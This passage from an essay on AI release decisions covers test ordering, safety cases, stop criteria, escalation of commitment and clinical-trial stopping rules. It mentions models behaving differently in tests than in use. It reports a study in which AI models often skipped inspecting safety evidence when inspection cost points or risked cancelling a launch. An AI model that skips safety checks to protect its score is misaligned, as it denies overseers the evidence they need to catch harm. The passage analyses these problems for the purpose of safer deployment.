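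The tests must also be conclusive. If the outsiders would find a real hole in the filters only half the time, the chance that their test fails is 20 percent instead of 40, and the ratio doubles to 50. Passing is less reassuring too, since it lowers the chance of a hole only from 40 percent to 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. Many AI tests are inconclusive in this way, partly because testers can make only a limited number of attempts.

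A failed test usually leads to repairs rather than cancellation. If the repair involves retraining the model, earlier test results describe the old version, which is another reason to start with the tests most likely to fail. A company in a hurry can run all the tests at once, but it may pay for some it didn't need.

### Why the reassuring work comes first

When every assumption behind a release must hold, only a failed test can end the testing early. Many teams would still start with the refusal tests, which makes sense if a manager measures progress by the number of tests passed, because these tests take little effort and are likely to pass. That order would also take the least effort if the company needed only one of several safeguards to work, because it could stop testing at the first success.

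Teams also underestimate the chance of failure. In Fortune (2016), McGrath blames sponsorship for the habit of treating assumptions as facts, citing the Iridium satellite phone network and Amazon's Fire phone. In the example above, if a sponsor puts the chance of a hole in the filters at 1 percent instead of 40 percent, the ratio for that test rises from 25 to 1,000 and the test moves from first place to last. Someone with no stake in the release should therefore estimate the probabilities before the team draws up its schedule.

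### Trials with entrepreneurs

The best field evidence on stating and testing assumptions comes from start-ups. The first trial, *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders received ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether their idea was feasible. The researchers taught one randomly chosen group to predict how their idea would perform and to test those predictions rigorously.

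*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) added three trials in Milan, Turin and London, bringing the total to 759 firms. The same instructors taught both groups the same tools, including surveys and experiments, but only the hypothesis-testing group had to explain why their business should work, derive hypotheses and use the tools to test them. A London founder who sold consumer electronics believed customers cared about solving a problem and not about technical details. He tested this by advertising some memory cards as solutions for particular devices, and they sold much better than the others. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund the research, founders in the hypothesis-testing group also learned to set clear thresholds for deciding whether the evidence supported a hypothesis.

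The training made founders 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their projects. About a third of all the founders did so, which implies roughly 39 percent with the training and 29 percent without it. Trained founders also gave up about 2.7 weeks earlier. The difference in abandonment was only 3.5 points in the original trial, which could easily have been chance, but between 9.6 and 15.8 points in the three later trials.

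The original trial had also found that founders trained in hypothesis testing more often made radical changes to their customers or to what they offered them. But across all four trials, the average number of such changes was about the same in both groups. The trained founders were 8.3 percentage points more likely to change course exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to do so more than twice.

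Firms in the hypothesis-testing group earned about 7,000 euros more on average, but this result is fragile. Many firms earned nothing, and one earned almost 1.5 million euros. If that firm was in the hypothesis-testing group, it added about 3,900 euros to the group's average, more than half of the difference. When the trials are analyzed separately, only the Turin trial shows a statistically significant effect on revenue.

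Camuffo and colleagues regard abandoning a project as a good outcome because it frees founders from ideas that are not worth pursuing, but nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have earned. Their explanation is that the training helps founders search more efficiently and also makes them demand stronger evidence before they commit, and that the second effect is stronger when founders decide whether to quit. If so, part of what founders learned was caution, which helps only people who were not cautious enough before. The higher revenue suggests that founders mostly dropped their weaker ideas, but it is the least secure of the results.

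*When do Entrepreneurs Benefit from Acting Like Scientists?* (Novelli and Spina, 2021) reports that, in a UK trial, training entrepreneurs to act like scientists helped firms with a well-developed business model. Firms at an earlier stage became more uncertain and did worse in the short run than similar firms without the training. Bocconi University describes a separate trial with 308 Italian founders, in which Gambardella and Messinese compared training founders to think like scientists with training them to think like designers. The "scientists" gave up sooner and had higher average revenue, while the "designers" tended to keep trying.

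Like the founders of these start-ups, leaders of AI companies are committed to an uncertain product and can skip inexpensive tests. Camuffo and colleagues cite a large American survey in which entrepreneurs often failed to take even the cheapest steps to find out what their ideas were worth, so cost is probably not the main obstacle to testing.

The differences are larger. A founder who wrongly carries on mostly loses their own time and money, and customers reveal the mistake within months. A company that wrongly releases a model may harm strangers, and it may learn nothing from a first year without incidents. People who misuse a model also adapt to its safeguards, whereas customers don't try to defeat a founder's experiment. The trials are good evidence that a few training sessions can make people more willing to stop, but they provide little evidence about whether the same training would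 help a company tell a safe release from a dangerous one.

### What a safety case assumes

A safety case is the closest thing an AI company has to a founder's theory of why the business should work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In its example, the objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and the evidence includes test results and reports from outside attackers. The scope states who can use the model and what the argument assumes. For example, it allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and tools. The company must write a new safety case once the model has improved by more than that, which makes the limit what RAND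 calls a signpost.

Most safety cases for a capable model rest on some version of the four assumptions below. The tests, signposts and hedges are examples a company could use.

| Assumption | Test that could refute it | Signpost after release | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation was adequate | A second team gets more time and tries to beat the first team's results | An outside laboratory gets the model to do something it failed to do in tests | Give the riskiest abilities only to customers whose identity the company has checked |
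| The model behaves in tests as it does in use | Testers disguise their tests as ordinary work and compare the results | Logs show conduct that never appeared in testing | Keep the model away from systems where it could do lasting damage |
| Safeguards withstand determined misuse | Skilled attackers get several weeks and a reward for success | A working bypass spreads among users | Keep a second filter of a different kind ready to switch on |
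| Monitoring notices failures in time | Staff stage a misuse without warning the monitoring team and time the response | Alerts wait longer before anyone reads them | Suspend an account automatically if nobody reads a serious alert within an hour |

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a doubt that, if correct, would invalidate part of an argument. Suppose a company claims that its filters prevent users from getting complete instructions for a weapon, and cites a two-week attack by outsiders that failed. One defeater is that somebody has since obtained the instructions, which would make the claim false. Another is that the attackers spent most of the two weeks waiting for access, which would undermine the evidence. A third is that they wrote only in English, in which case the evidence is sound but does not cover users who write in other languages. The company writes each doubt next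 to the step it threatens, then either answers it with evidence or marks it as unresolved, so that whoever approves the release can see which doubts remain.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting much of the practice. They mainly criticize AI safety cases for usually justifying a finished model at the moment of deployment, largely because testers found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the argument for their safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan want a safety case to begin before development and continue until the company retires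 the system.

Critics also object to how AI researchers construct safety arguments. One published template supports the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly with evidence, without explaining why the evidence is sufficient. A failed attack shows that a system is safe only if the attackers were good enough, and an argument built this way can leave that assumption unstated. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms a decision already made.

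Feakins and colleagues propose starting from hazards instead. The company identifies what could cause harm, removes the hazard if possible and otherwise reduces its likelihood or severity. Someone with the authority must then accept the remaining risk or pay for further reductions. They note that even a tiny probability of catastrophe seems unacceptable if the harm is infinite. The break-even threshold, B/(B + H), gives the same result because it falls to zero as H grows. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop reducing a risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

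The criticism of timing is convincing, but the comparison with engines has limits. An engineer can often calculate how a design change will affect an engine, but nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from the decisions made in training it. The argument for releasing an AI system will therefore have to rely more on tests, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly on such systems. In their example, a company reduces the risk of weapons-related answers by adding one imperfect kind of training to another. The example does not show how much risk remains, which is what the person accepting that risk most needs to know.

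### Do AI models ask for the evidence?

As companies hand more work to AI agents, a model may have to decide whether to look at safety evidence. Tafveez (2026) tested this in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, using 900 invented scenarios in fields such as healthcare and cybersecurity. A model could deploy a system immediately or inspect the safety evidence first. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and halting earned nothing. Tafveez varied the chance of a problem (10, 40 or 70 percent), its severity, the form of the evidence and the points deducted for inspecting it (0 to 60). In a further condition, inspecting the evidence could get the project cancelled.

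When the scenario offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it 96 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 percent, GPT-5.5 68 percent and o3 48 percent. The severity of the possible problem made the most difference. For o3, the rate rose from 15 percent when the problem was negligible to 89 percent when it was severe. Raising the chance of a problem from 10 to 70 percent had much less effect, adding 13 to 21 percentage points for every model except Opus, which already inspected the report almost every time.

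Tafveez treats this weak response to probability as a notable gap, because the models mostly justified their choices by weighing expected gains and losses. It may be less of a mistake than it looks. If problems in the two more serious categories always cause a failure and those in the two milder ones never do, inspecting for a serious problem is worth up to 15 points when its chance is 10 percent and up to 105 points at 70 percent. A score-maximising model would then spend 30 or 60 points on an inspection only at the higher probabilities, and would never spend points looking for a mild problem. Averaged over the four amounts charged for inspection and the four levels of severity, its inspection rate would rise by about 25 percentage points, not far above the rise Tafveez measured.

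More worryingly, whether the models inspected the evidence also depended on the consequences of inspecting and how the evidence was presented. In a selected set of 50 scenarios, all four models always inspected when it was free and created no obligations. When they had to give up 60 points to inspect, the rate fell to 72 percent for Opus, 33 percent for GPT-5.5, 32 percent for Sonnet and 18 percent for o3. When inspection was free but could delay or cancel the launch, o3 inspected only 40 percent of the time. This rose to 86 percent when o3 would still have to fix any problem but no longer risked cancellation. In borderline cases, Tafveez replaced vague background records with a named report that the model could search for. This changed between 48 and 80 percent of the decisions to skip inspection, although it added no information about the risk, and the models often did not mention the change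 when explaining their choice.

Once the models had seen a serious problem, they usually stopped, making the expected choice in 88 to 100 percent of cases that called for a halt. They were less reliable in deciding to look for problems, even though the scenarios made that decision easier than it would be in practice by telling them that evidence might exist and offering them the choice of inspecting it. A company that lets an agent deploy software should therefore require the safety check and not lower the agent's score for running it.

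## Writing stop criteria in advance, and whether people keep to them

A bad test result stops a release only if the people in charge treat it as a reason to stop. By writing a stop criterion, they commit to doing so before they know whether stopping will be inconvenient. But a company can write a criterion that never forces it to do anything, and people sometimes carry on even when a clear criterion has been met.

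### The parts of a usable criterion

Take the commitment "we will pause if risks become unacceptable". It sounds strict, but it could never force anyone to pause, because it leaves the company to decide later which risks count and how much risk to accept. Adding a measurable state and a date, as Duke recommends, would help. The company would still not know who has to act, or what to do if the test is late. For a public release, a usable version might read:

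> By noon on 12 March, outside testers will have spent at least 300 hours trying to get the release version of the model to give complete instructions for any of 20 listed weapons tasks. If they succeed at even one, the head of deployment will postpone the launch until the filters have changed and a new team has failed at the same test. If the testers have worked fewer than 300 hours by the deadline, or have tested a different version, the head of deployment will act as if they had succeeded. Once testing begins, nobody may loosen this criterion without a written reason and the signature of the chair of the safety committee, who does not work on the release.

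Each part closes off a way of carrying on regardless.

| Part | In this criterion | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Observable state | Testers obtain complete instructions | Staff argue about whether the risk is real |
| Threshold | One task out of 20 | Staff explain away each success as an exception |
| Date | Noon on 12 March | Testing continues until after the launch |
| Action | Cancel the launch until a new team fails | The company "takes the result into account" |
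| Person who acts | Head of deployment | Everyone waits for somebody else |
| Missing data | Treat the test as failed | A team avoids a bad result by starting the test late |
| How to change it | Written reason and an outside signature | The team relaxes the threshold after seeing the result |

The threshold should be the result at which the estimated chance of failure exceeds the break-even probability. If a team instead chooses a threshold it expects the model to pass, the criterion is unlikely to stop deployment.

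Even this version requires some judgement, because someone has to decide whether a set of instructions is "complete". The company can name an expert in advance to make that decision, and can also agree on a few examples of complete and incomplete instructions.

A tripwire could use the same test with a lower threshold. For instance, if the testers get partial instructions for three tasks, the head of deployment must hold a review within two days. The launch should stay on hold by default until the reviewers agree. Otherwise, its supporters can win by prolonging the argument. Companies can also turn a stop criterion into a tripwire by accident if someone responds to a result that meets it by calling a meeting to discuss what to do.

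### Why people carry on with failing plans

The psychologist Barry Staw published the classic experiment on escalation of commitment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play a financial executive allocating a company's research money. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others were told that a predecessor had already chosen. The students then learned how the chosen division had done over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had made the first choice themselves gave the chosen division an average of $13.1 million if it had done badly and $9.2 million if it had done well. Those whose predecessor had made the choice gave it $9.4 million after bad results and $8.4 million after good ones.

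A struggling division may need more money no matter who chose it. Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people invest more in a failing choice to show they were right to make it.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this result. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who instead invested more in the more promising projects. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's online record of replications lists that attempt as failed and one by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) as mixed. A preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

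The wider literature is more favourable. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined the results of more than 35 years of research on what causes escalation. They concluded that self-justification was a powerful cause. They also found that students escalated about as much as working professionals, which matters because so many of the experiments use students. But the analysis predates the failed replication, and it would overstate the effects if journals were more likely to publish studies that found them. Nearly all the experiments also use invented scenarios in which nobody can lose money or a job.

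People can also persist with a failing project when they have no earlier decision to justify. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, gave 142 MBA students and midlevel managers a case about a company that makes emission valves for trucks. Some participants decided whether to launch a new valve, and were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. The others only gave a boss their anonymous opinion of the product's prospects. Everyone then read that, two years later, the valve had a production problem nobody could correct, and that the company would do better to drop it and sell the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 people who had not wanted to launch, or whose forecasts implied that they would not have. Of the other 130, 52 percent chose to continue.

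People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue. But having made that decision had no significant effect of its own once the researchers accounted for what participants believed about the product after reading the bad news. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that participants continued mainly because they didn't revise their early optimism enough. So someone at an AI company who has heard for months that the safeguards work could discount a bad test result even if they never approved anything.

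### Remedies that experimenters have compared

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several remedies. Three worked best: making a bad outcome less threatening to the person deciding, setting minimum targets that would lead to a change of policy if missed, and judging people by how they made the decision instead of by its outcome. The evidence for the last of these has since weakened, because other researchers using closely matched materials failed to reproduce the effect.

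Minimum targets are the closest of these to stop criteria, and the next large study, *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997), suggests that it matters who sets them. The researchers gave senior executives an earlier version of the valve case, and between 45 and 100 percent of them continued with the failing product, depending on the condition. The researchers also showed the same financial information to 20 academic experts, who all chose to stop.

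The researchers then tried five decision aids. Giving managers better information did not help much, and neither did having them commit at launch to decision rules they had written themselves. Stopping was more common when managers had to commit to a rule that was already fixed, or when a new person decided whether to continue. Managers who write their own rule may choose a lenient threshold or feel entitled to reinterpret it later. Either would be a problem for AI companies, which mostly write their own criteria. A company could reduce the problem by having people outside the release team set the thresholds.

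The evidence for bringing in a new person to make the later decision is less consistent. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, found only conditional support in a working organisation for separating the first decision from the later one. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) question whether a new person is necessary when an early investment creates the option to continue later, as it would in many staged releases.

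A clear rule can even make people more likely to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students another version of the valve case, in which the product's market share had slipped to 23.75 percent. Half had read that the share must be at least 25 percent, and the rest had no such rule. Liang left out five students who had decided against the launch. The table shows how many of the others chose to continue.

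| | Rule: at least 25% | No rule |
|---|---|---|
| Had launched the product themselves | 77% | 67% |
| Had taken over from someone else | 69% | 35% |
| All students | 73% | 51% |

Although the product had failed to meet the rule, students who had the rule continued the product more often than students who didn't. The difference was large among students who had taken over the product, but small enough to be due to chance among those who had launched it. The rule therefore removed most of the advantage of having a newcomer decide.

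Liang argues that the rule gave the students an easier goal, so they compared 23.75 percent with 25 percent rather than with the company's original hopes, and felt that they were almost there. Their answers fit this account, since students with the rule rated the product's performance as less bad and the company's objective as easier to reach.

The rule in that experiment did not specify what to do if the product missed the target. In a follow-up, Liang gave some students a rule that the company should terminate the project if its share fell below 10 percent, and then reported a share of 9.5 percent. Of the students with the rule, 60 percent continued, compared with 43 percent of those without it. This difference is weaker evidence, and the percentages and test statistic fit a sample of 94 people, although 121 should have remained after exclusions. Liang also never tested a wide miss, so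 the experiments cannot confirm that the closeness of the miss caused the effect. But it would explain why fixed rules helped the executives in 1997 and backfired here.

A company can guard against excusing a narrow miss by writing into the criterion that it still counts as a miss. It could also tell the person who has to act on the result only whether the model passed, and give the exact score to the engineers who will fix the model.

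Stop criteria can also lead people to quit too early. Chip Heath's *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) argues that people set mental budgets for projects and tend to quit once they have spent them, even if continuing would be profitable. In a laboratory study with real money, participants stopped investing too early. Heath expected people to overspend mainly when they had set no budget or could not easily track their spending.

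Suppose someone has budgeted 100 euros for repairing a bicycle and has already spent 95. Another 20 euros would finish the job and make the bicycle worth 60 euros more than it is now. Refusing to spend the 20 because it would break the budget would be a mistake. An AI company would make the same mistake if it promised to abandon a model once safety testing had cost 5 million dollars. The amount already spent doesn't show whether the model is safe or how much further tests would reveal. A budget can still be useful as a tripwire, because spending much more than planned suggests that the plan was wrong about something.

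### Plans to quit and plans to think again

Psychologists have also tested what a plan should tell people to do when things go badly. In *Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Course of Action*, Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) studied if-then plans, which link a situation to a response, much as stop criteria and tripwires do.

In one study, 183 people at the University of Hamburg took a general knowledge test and chose one of three strategies, which differed in how many questions appeared on the screen at once. Participants had to explain their choice in writing, which is known to make people stick with it. Some then repeated to themselves that they would work only with the best strategy. Others added a plan to switch strategies if they received disappointing feedback, or a plan to think about how the strategy had been going. A control group repeated nothing.

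After 20 screens, everyone received a mediocre score for the first ten. On the other ten, the computer had told half the participants that they were doing much better and half that they were doing much worse. Participants could then keep or change their strategy, and the table shows how many changed it.

| What participants repeated | Recent results got worse | Recent results got better |
|---|---|---|
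| Nothing | 39% | 32% |
| Goal only | 39% | 36% |
| Goal and plan to switch | 58% | 57% |
| Goal and plan to think | 70% | 35% |

The goal alone made almost no difference, which suggests that promises to "always put safety first" may have little effect. People with a plan to switch were more likely to do so, regardless of recent results. Those with a plan to think took recent results into account, switching often when things were getting worse and rarely when they were improving. In a second experiment, time pressure strengthened the effect of the plan to switch but not the effect of the plan to think.

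These results suggest using a stop criterion when staff must act quickly, for example when monitoring detects serious misuse of the model at night. A tripwire makes more sense when a company has a week to consider a puzzling test result. But the stakes in the experiment were tiny, and each cell of the table had only 22 to 24 people. The feedback was also computer-generated and didn't depend on the strategy participants chose, so we can't tell which of them decided well.

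More than 40 percent of people who had a plan to switch still did not switch. They had to judge for themselves whether their feedback was "disappointing", and the score they saw fell between "moderate" and "poor". A numerical threshold would have removed the need for that judgment, but nobody tested whether more people would have switched with one.

### What happened when scientists wrote their plans down

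Preregistration in science is similar to writing stop criteria in advance, and it has been tried on a much larger scale. Researchers record their hypothesis and how they will test it before they see the data. They usually hope for a particular result, as a team with a launch date does, and they can often get it by changing the analysis after seeing the data.

Registered reports are a stricter form of preregistration, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever it finds. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers but only 44 percent of the registered reports.

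Some of that gap probably reflects which studies researchers submit as registered reports. More than half of these reports repeated earlier work, often because someone doubted it. But only 50 percent of those that tested new ideas had positive results, compared with 96 percent of other psychology papers, so the choice of studies probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Preregistration seems to do much less without the journal's advance agreement to publish. *Preregistration in Practice*, by van den Akker and colleagues, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered, and found no lower rate of positive results among the preregistered ones. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found that preregistering an experiment did not by itself reduce signs that researchers had manipulated their analyses, but that there were fewer such signs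 when researchers had also published a detailed analysis plan. Many registrations are too vague to rule anything out, as is the promise to pause if risks become unacceptable.

Researchers also depart from their plans, often without saying so. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 studies that had a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. The most common departures were in sample sizes, rules for excluding data and statistical analysis. Many were probably harmless or even improvements, but readers who relied on the badge would not have known about the undisclosed ones.

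These authors had published their plans and knew that anyone could compare them with the finished papers. An AI company that keeps its criteria private faces even less scrutiny. A company that will not publish its criteria can at least give a dated copy to an outside evaluator, who later compares it with what happened.

Registered reports probably work better because an outsider approves the plan, researchers have to consult the editor before departing from it, and a negative result no longer keeps them from publishing. The nearest equivalent for an AI company would be to make sure that nobody's bonus or promotion depends on the launch going ahead. This fits Simonson and Staw's finding that people escalate their commitment less when failure threatens them less.

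### Fixed rules and judgement at the time

If people bend their plans to get the answer they want, a company might do best to apply its criteria mechanically. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) give some support for this in *Discretion in Hiring*, a study of 15 firms that began using a test to score applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could overrule the test, but the more often a manager seemed to do so, the sooner their hires left, so the exceptions mostly reflected mistakes or personal preferences rather than useful knowledge about the applicants.

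Fixed rules also affect what staff do before the result arrives. A team that expects to get an exception will spend its time preparing the argument for one, but it has more reason to repair the filters if it knows that no exception is possible.

The standard reply comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who generally favoured formulas over expert judgement. Meehl imagined a formula that predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, if testers extracted what looked like a complete set of instructions from a model, but a chemist found that the recipe produced only salt water, stopping the release would achieve very little.

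The hiring study is also a limited guide to AI, because the firms' test drew on data about many earlier workers, whereas an AI company writes its criteria with little or no experience of comparable releases. The company's thresholds will contain more errors, so there is more for good judgement to correct.

Companies can resolve much of this disagreement by making stop criteria work in only one direction. If a model triggers a criterion, the company must stop, but a model that triggers none of them is not automatically cleared for release. Staff can still stop if they notice something alarming that no criterion covers. The remaining dispute is about whether they should ever be able to use their judgement to override a criterion and deploy anyway.

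Exceptions that are easy to foresee belong in the criterion. In the chemist's case, the company could have required an expert to confirm within three days that the instructions would work, with the launch on hold until then. Trying to list every exception would produce a document that nobody could apply, so some surprises will remain.

### Exceptions that need approval

A common compromise is to allow an exception only if someone writes it down, justifies it and gets another person's approval. Whether this works better than a strict rule depends on how often the approver makes mistakes and how serious those mistakes are.

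Return to the earlier example, in which success was worth 1 and failure cost 99. Releasing the model was worth 0.8 on average if the chance of failure was 0.2 percent, and −9 if it was 10 percent. Now suppose that a model has met a stop criterion, and that in one such case out of five the alarm is false and the lower chance of failure is the true one. A strict rule always stops, which is worth 0. If the approver grants an exception in a share s of the false alarms and a share e of the real ones, allowing exceptions is worth

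0.2 × 0.8 × s − 0.8 × 9 × e = 0.16s − 7.2e.

This is above zero only if e is less than s/45. Even an approver who recognises every false alarm must wrongly approve fewer than one in 45 of the real ones. If the approver wrongly approved one in 20, the company would lose 0.2 on average compared with a strict rule.

The requirement is much easier to meet if mistakes do less damage. Suppose a staged release reduces the loss from a failure from 99 to 19. A release is then worth 0.96 after a false alarm and −1 after a real one, so the approver can wrongly approve a release after almost one real alarm in four. A company can reasonably allow exceptions for a small release that it can reverse within an hour, but it should allow none for a step such as publishing the weights unless its approver is extraordinarily reliable.

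The experiments give little reason to assume that an approver from outside the team will reliably keep to the criterion. In Liang's study, people with no stake in the product still continued when it had narrowly missed the target. An approver from another department may also share the company's early optimism about the model. It would help if the approver read the criterion and the test results and wrote down a provisional decision before hearing the team's case for an exception.

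Requiring a written reason for overriding a stop criterion does little on its own, because people who want to continue can usually think of one. The company should accept only information that was unavailable when it wrote the criterion. That could include a chemist's finding that the recipe fails, but not the expense of a delay, which everyone knew about from the start. The approver can also ask whether the company would have given the same kind of evidence as much weight if it had favoured stopping. For example, the company should not go ahead with a launch because of one chemist's opinion if it would not have cancelled the launch on the same basis.

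A team could avoid asking for an exception to a stop criterion by getting the criterion changed, and a company's leaders can rewrite the policy that contains it, as Anthropic has done several times. Changes made before testing begins are much less suspicious, because nobody knows yet whom they will help. Once testing has begun, the company can let anyone propose a stricter criterion but should treat any proposal to loosen one as a request for an exception.

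The company should also count the exceptions it grants to its stop criteria. If it grants them in eight of the first ten cases in which a model meets a criterion, either the thresholds are badly wrong or the approver is not really checking. A reviewer outside the release team can find out which by looking at what happened after each exception. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, the reviewer would have to judge the reasons given at the time instead.

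## How clinical trials decide when to stop

Medical statisticians have written stop criteria as exact numbers since the 1970s. In a typical trial, researchers assign patients at random to a new drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, then count deaths, heart attacks or some other outcome in each group. The results arrive over months or years. Researchers should check them before the planned end in case the drug is killing people, but if they check often, they will sometimes see a pattern that is only chance.

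A trial can stop early for harm, for benefit, or for futility, meaning it has little chance of success even if it runs to the end. Stopping for benefit is a decision to go ahead with the drug, because more patients will usually get it. Much of the mathematics of stopping rules is meant to keep people from making that decision too soon.

### Why repeated looks mislead

Statisticians usually summarise the difference between two groups as a test statistic, Z, which is the difference divided by its standard error. If the drug does nothing, Z varies around zero and has a 5 percent chance of falling above 1.96 or below -1.96. A researcher who looks once, at the end, and announces an effect if Z is outside that range therefore has a 5 percent chance of a false positive.

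Each extra look at the data increases the chance of a false positive. If the drug has no effect, the probability that Z is beyond 1.96 at one or more of five equally spaced looks is about 14 percent, and with ten looks about 19 percent. Five independent tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. The figure for a trial is lower because each look includes all the data from earlier looks, so the results tend to agree. But it keeps rising with the number of looks, and a researcher who could keep recruiting and checking forever would eventually find a statistically significant effect of a useless drug.

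### Boundaries for five looks

The remedy is to require a larger Z at each look, which keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5 percent. The value Z must cross is called a stopping boundary. The table gives three well-known sets of boundaries for a trial with five equally spaced looks.

| Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming | Haybittle-Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3 |
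| 40% | 2.41 | 3.23 | 3 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3 |
| 80% | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3 |
| 100% | 2.41 | 2.04 | about 1.96 |

Pocock's boundary is the same at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's boundary starts very high and falls as data accumulate, following the formula 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k. Haybittle and Peto require an extreme result at every look before the last. Versions of their rule differ slightly, and *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* uses a p-value of 0.001, which corresponds to a Z of 3.29.

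A trial with Z = 2.8 at the first look would stop under Pocock's rule and continue under the others. A trial that reached the end with Z = 2.2 would fail under Pocock's rule, although the same result would have counted as a success if nobody had looked at the data early. Researchers dislike explaining that outcome, which is one reason many prefer O'Brien-Fleming.

Pocock's rule also requires researchers to plan for a larger trial. To keep a 90 percent chance of detecting the planned effect with five looks, they must be ready to recruit about 21 percent more patients than for a single look, compared with about 3 percent more under O'Brien-Fleming. But if the drug works as well as planned, trials using Pocock's rule stop sooner on average, needing about 69 percent as many patients as a trial with one look, compared with 75 percent under O'Brien-Fleming.

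Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's original methods require statisticians to fix the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Real trials rarely follow such a schedule, because patients enrol slowly or news from another trial forces an extra meeting. In 1983 Gordon Lan and David DeMets solved this problem with the spending function, which specifies how much of the 5 percent risk of a false positive the trial may have used once a given share of the data is in. The statisticians then calculate the boundary for each look from the additional risk allowed since the previous one.

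One such function, which *An automated platform trial framework for A/B testing* gives as an approximation to Pocock's boundaries, allows

5 × ln(1 + 1.718t)

percentage points by the time a share t of the data has arrived. Halfway through, that is 3.1 of the 5 points. The function that imitates O'Brien-Fleming has used only about 0.3 by then and keeps the rest for later. The timing of a look must not depend on the results, though. If someone calls an extra meeting because the last Z was almost significant, the 5 percent guarantee no longer holds exactly.

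### Stopping because success is unlikely

To decide whether a trial is futile, statisticians often calculate its conditional power, which is the chance that it will end in success, given the results so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Suppose that a share t of the data is in, and let θ be the average final Z that the assumed effect would produce over a whole trial. The data so far contribute Z√t to the final Z. The remaining data will add θ(1 − t) on average, with a standard deviation of √(1 − t). If success means a final Z above 1.96, ignoring the small correction for earlier looks, conditional power is

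Φ[(Z√t + θ(1 − t) − 1.96) / √(1 − t)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

Suppose a trial is halfway through with Z = 0.5. The first half contributes 0.5 × 0.71 = 0.35 to the final Z. If the current trend continues, the second half will add another 0.35, for an average final Z of 0.71. That is 1.77 standard deviations short of 1.96, so the chance of success is about 4 percent. But the researchers designed the trial to have 90 percent power for an effect of θ = 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24. If that effect is real, the second half will add 1.62. The average final Z is then 1.97, and the chance of success is about 51 percent.

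The gap comes entirely from the assumption about patients not yet treated. The planned effect now looks optimistic, since a drug that worked that well would produce a halfway Z of 0.5 or less in under 4 percent of trials. But the current trend is a very rough estimate, and the planned effect is still just inside the 95 percent confidence interval. Statisticians can also average over the possible effects, weighting each by how well it fits the data. If they start out favouring no effect, this gives about 11 percent.

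Conditional power in this trial is 4 percent under the current trend and 51 percent under the planned effect. A team that stops whenever conditional power is below 20 percent would therefore stop if it used the current trend and continue if it used the planned effect. It has to choose the assumption before the first look at the data. Otherwise, people can cite whichever correctly calculated figure supports the decision they want.

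Using the planned effect limits how often a team abandons a useful drug. If the team stops only when conditional power under that effect is below 20 percent, every trial it abandons had at least an 80 percent chance of failing anyway. The chance of missing a real effect can then rise from 10 percent to at most 10/0.8 = 12.5 percent. But using the planned effect also keeps more patients in trials of drugs that don't work.

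The conditional power needed to justify continuing a trial depends on what the sponsor and the patients stand to gain or lose. If the second half costs 20 million dollars and success is worth 500 million to the sponsor, the sponsor breaks even at a 4 percent chance of success. Patients who might otherwise be taking a better treatment could reasonably want a higher chance.

The choice of stopping boundary can matter as much as the choice of assumption. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applies different stopping rules to a completed trial in myeloma, a blood cancer. Two-thirds of the way through, the treatment had reduced the rate of relapse or death by 12 or 13 percent, depending on how many events each design required by then. An O'Brien-Fleming design would have narrowly allowed the trial to continue, while a Pocock design would have stopped it for futility.

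### Why harm needs less proof

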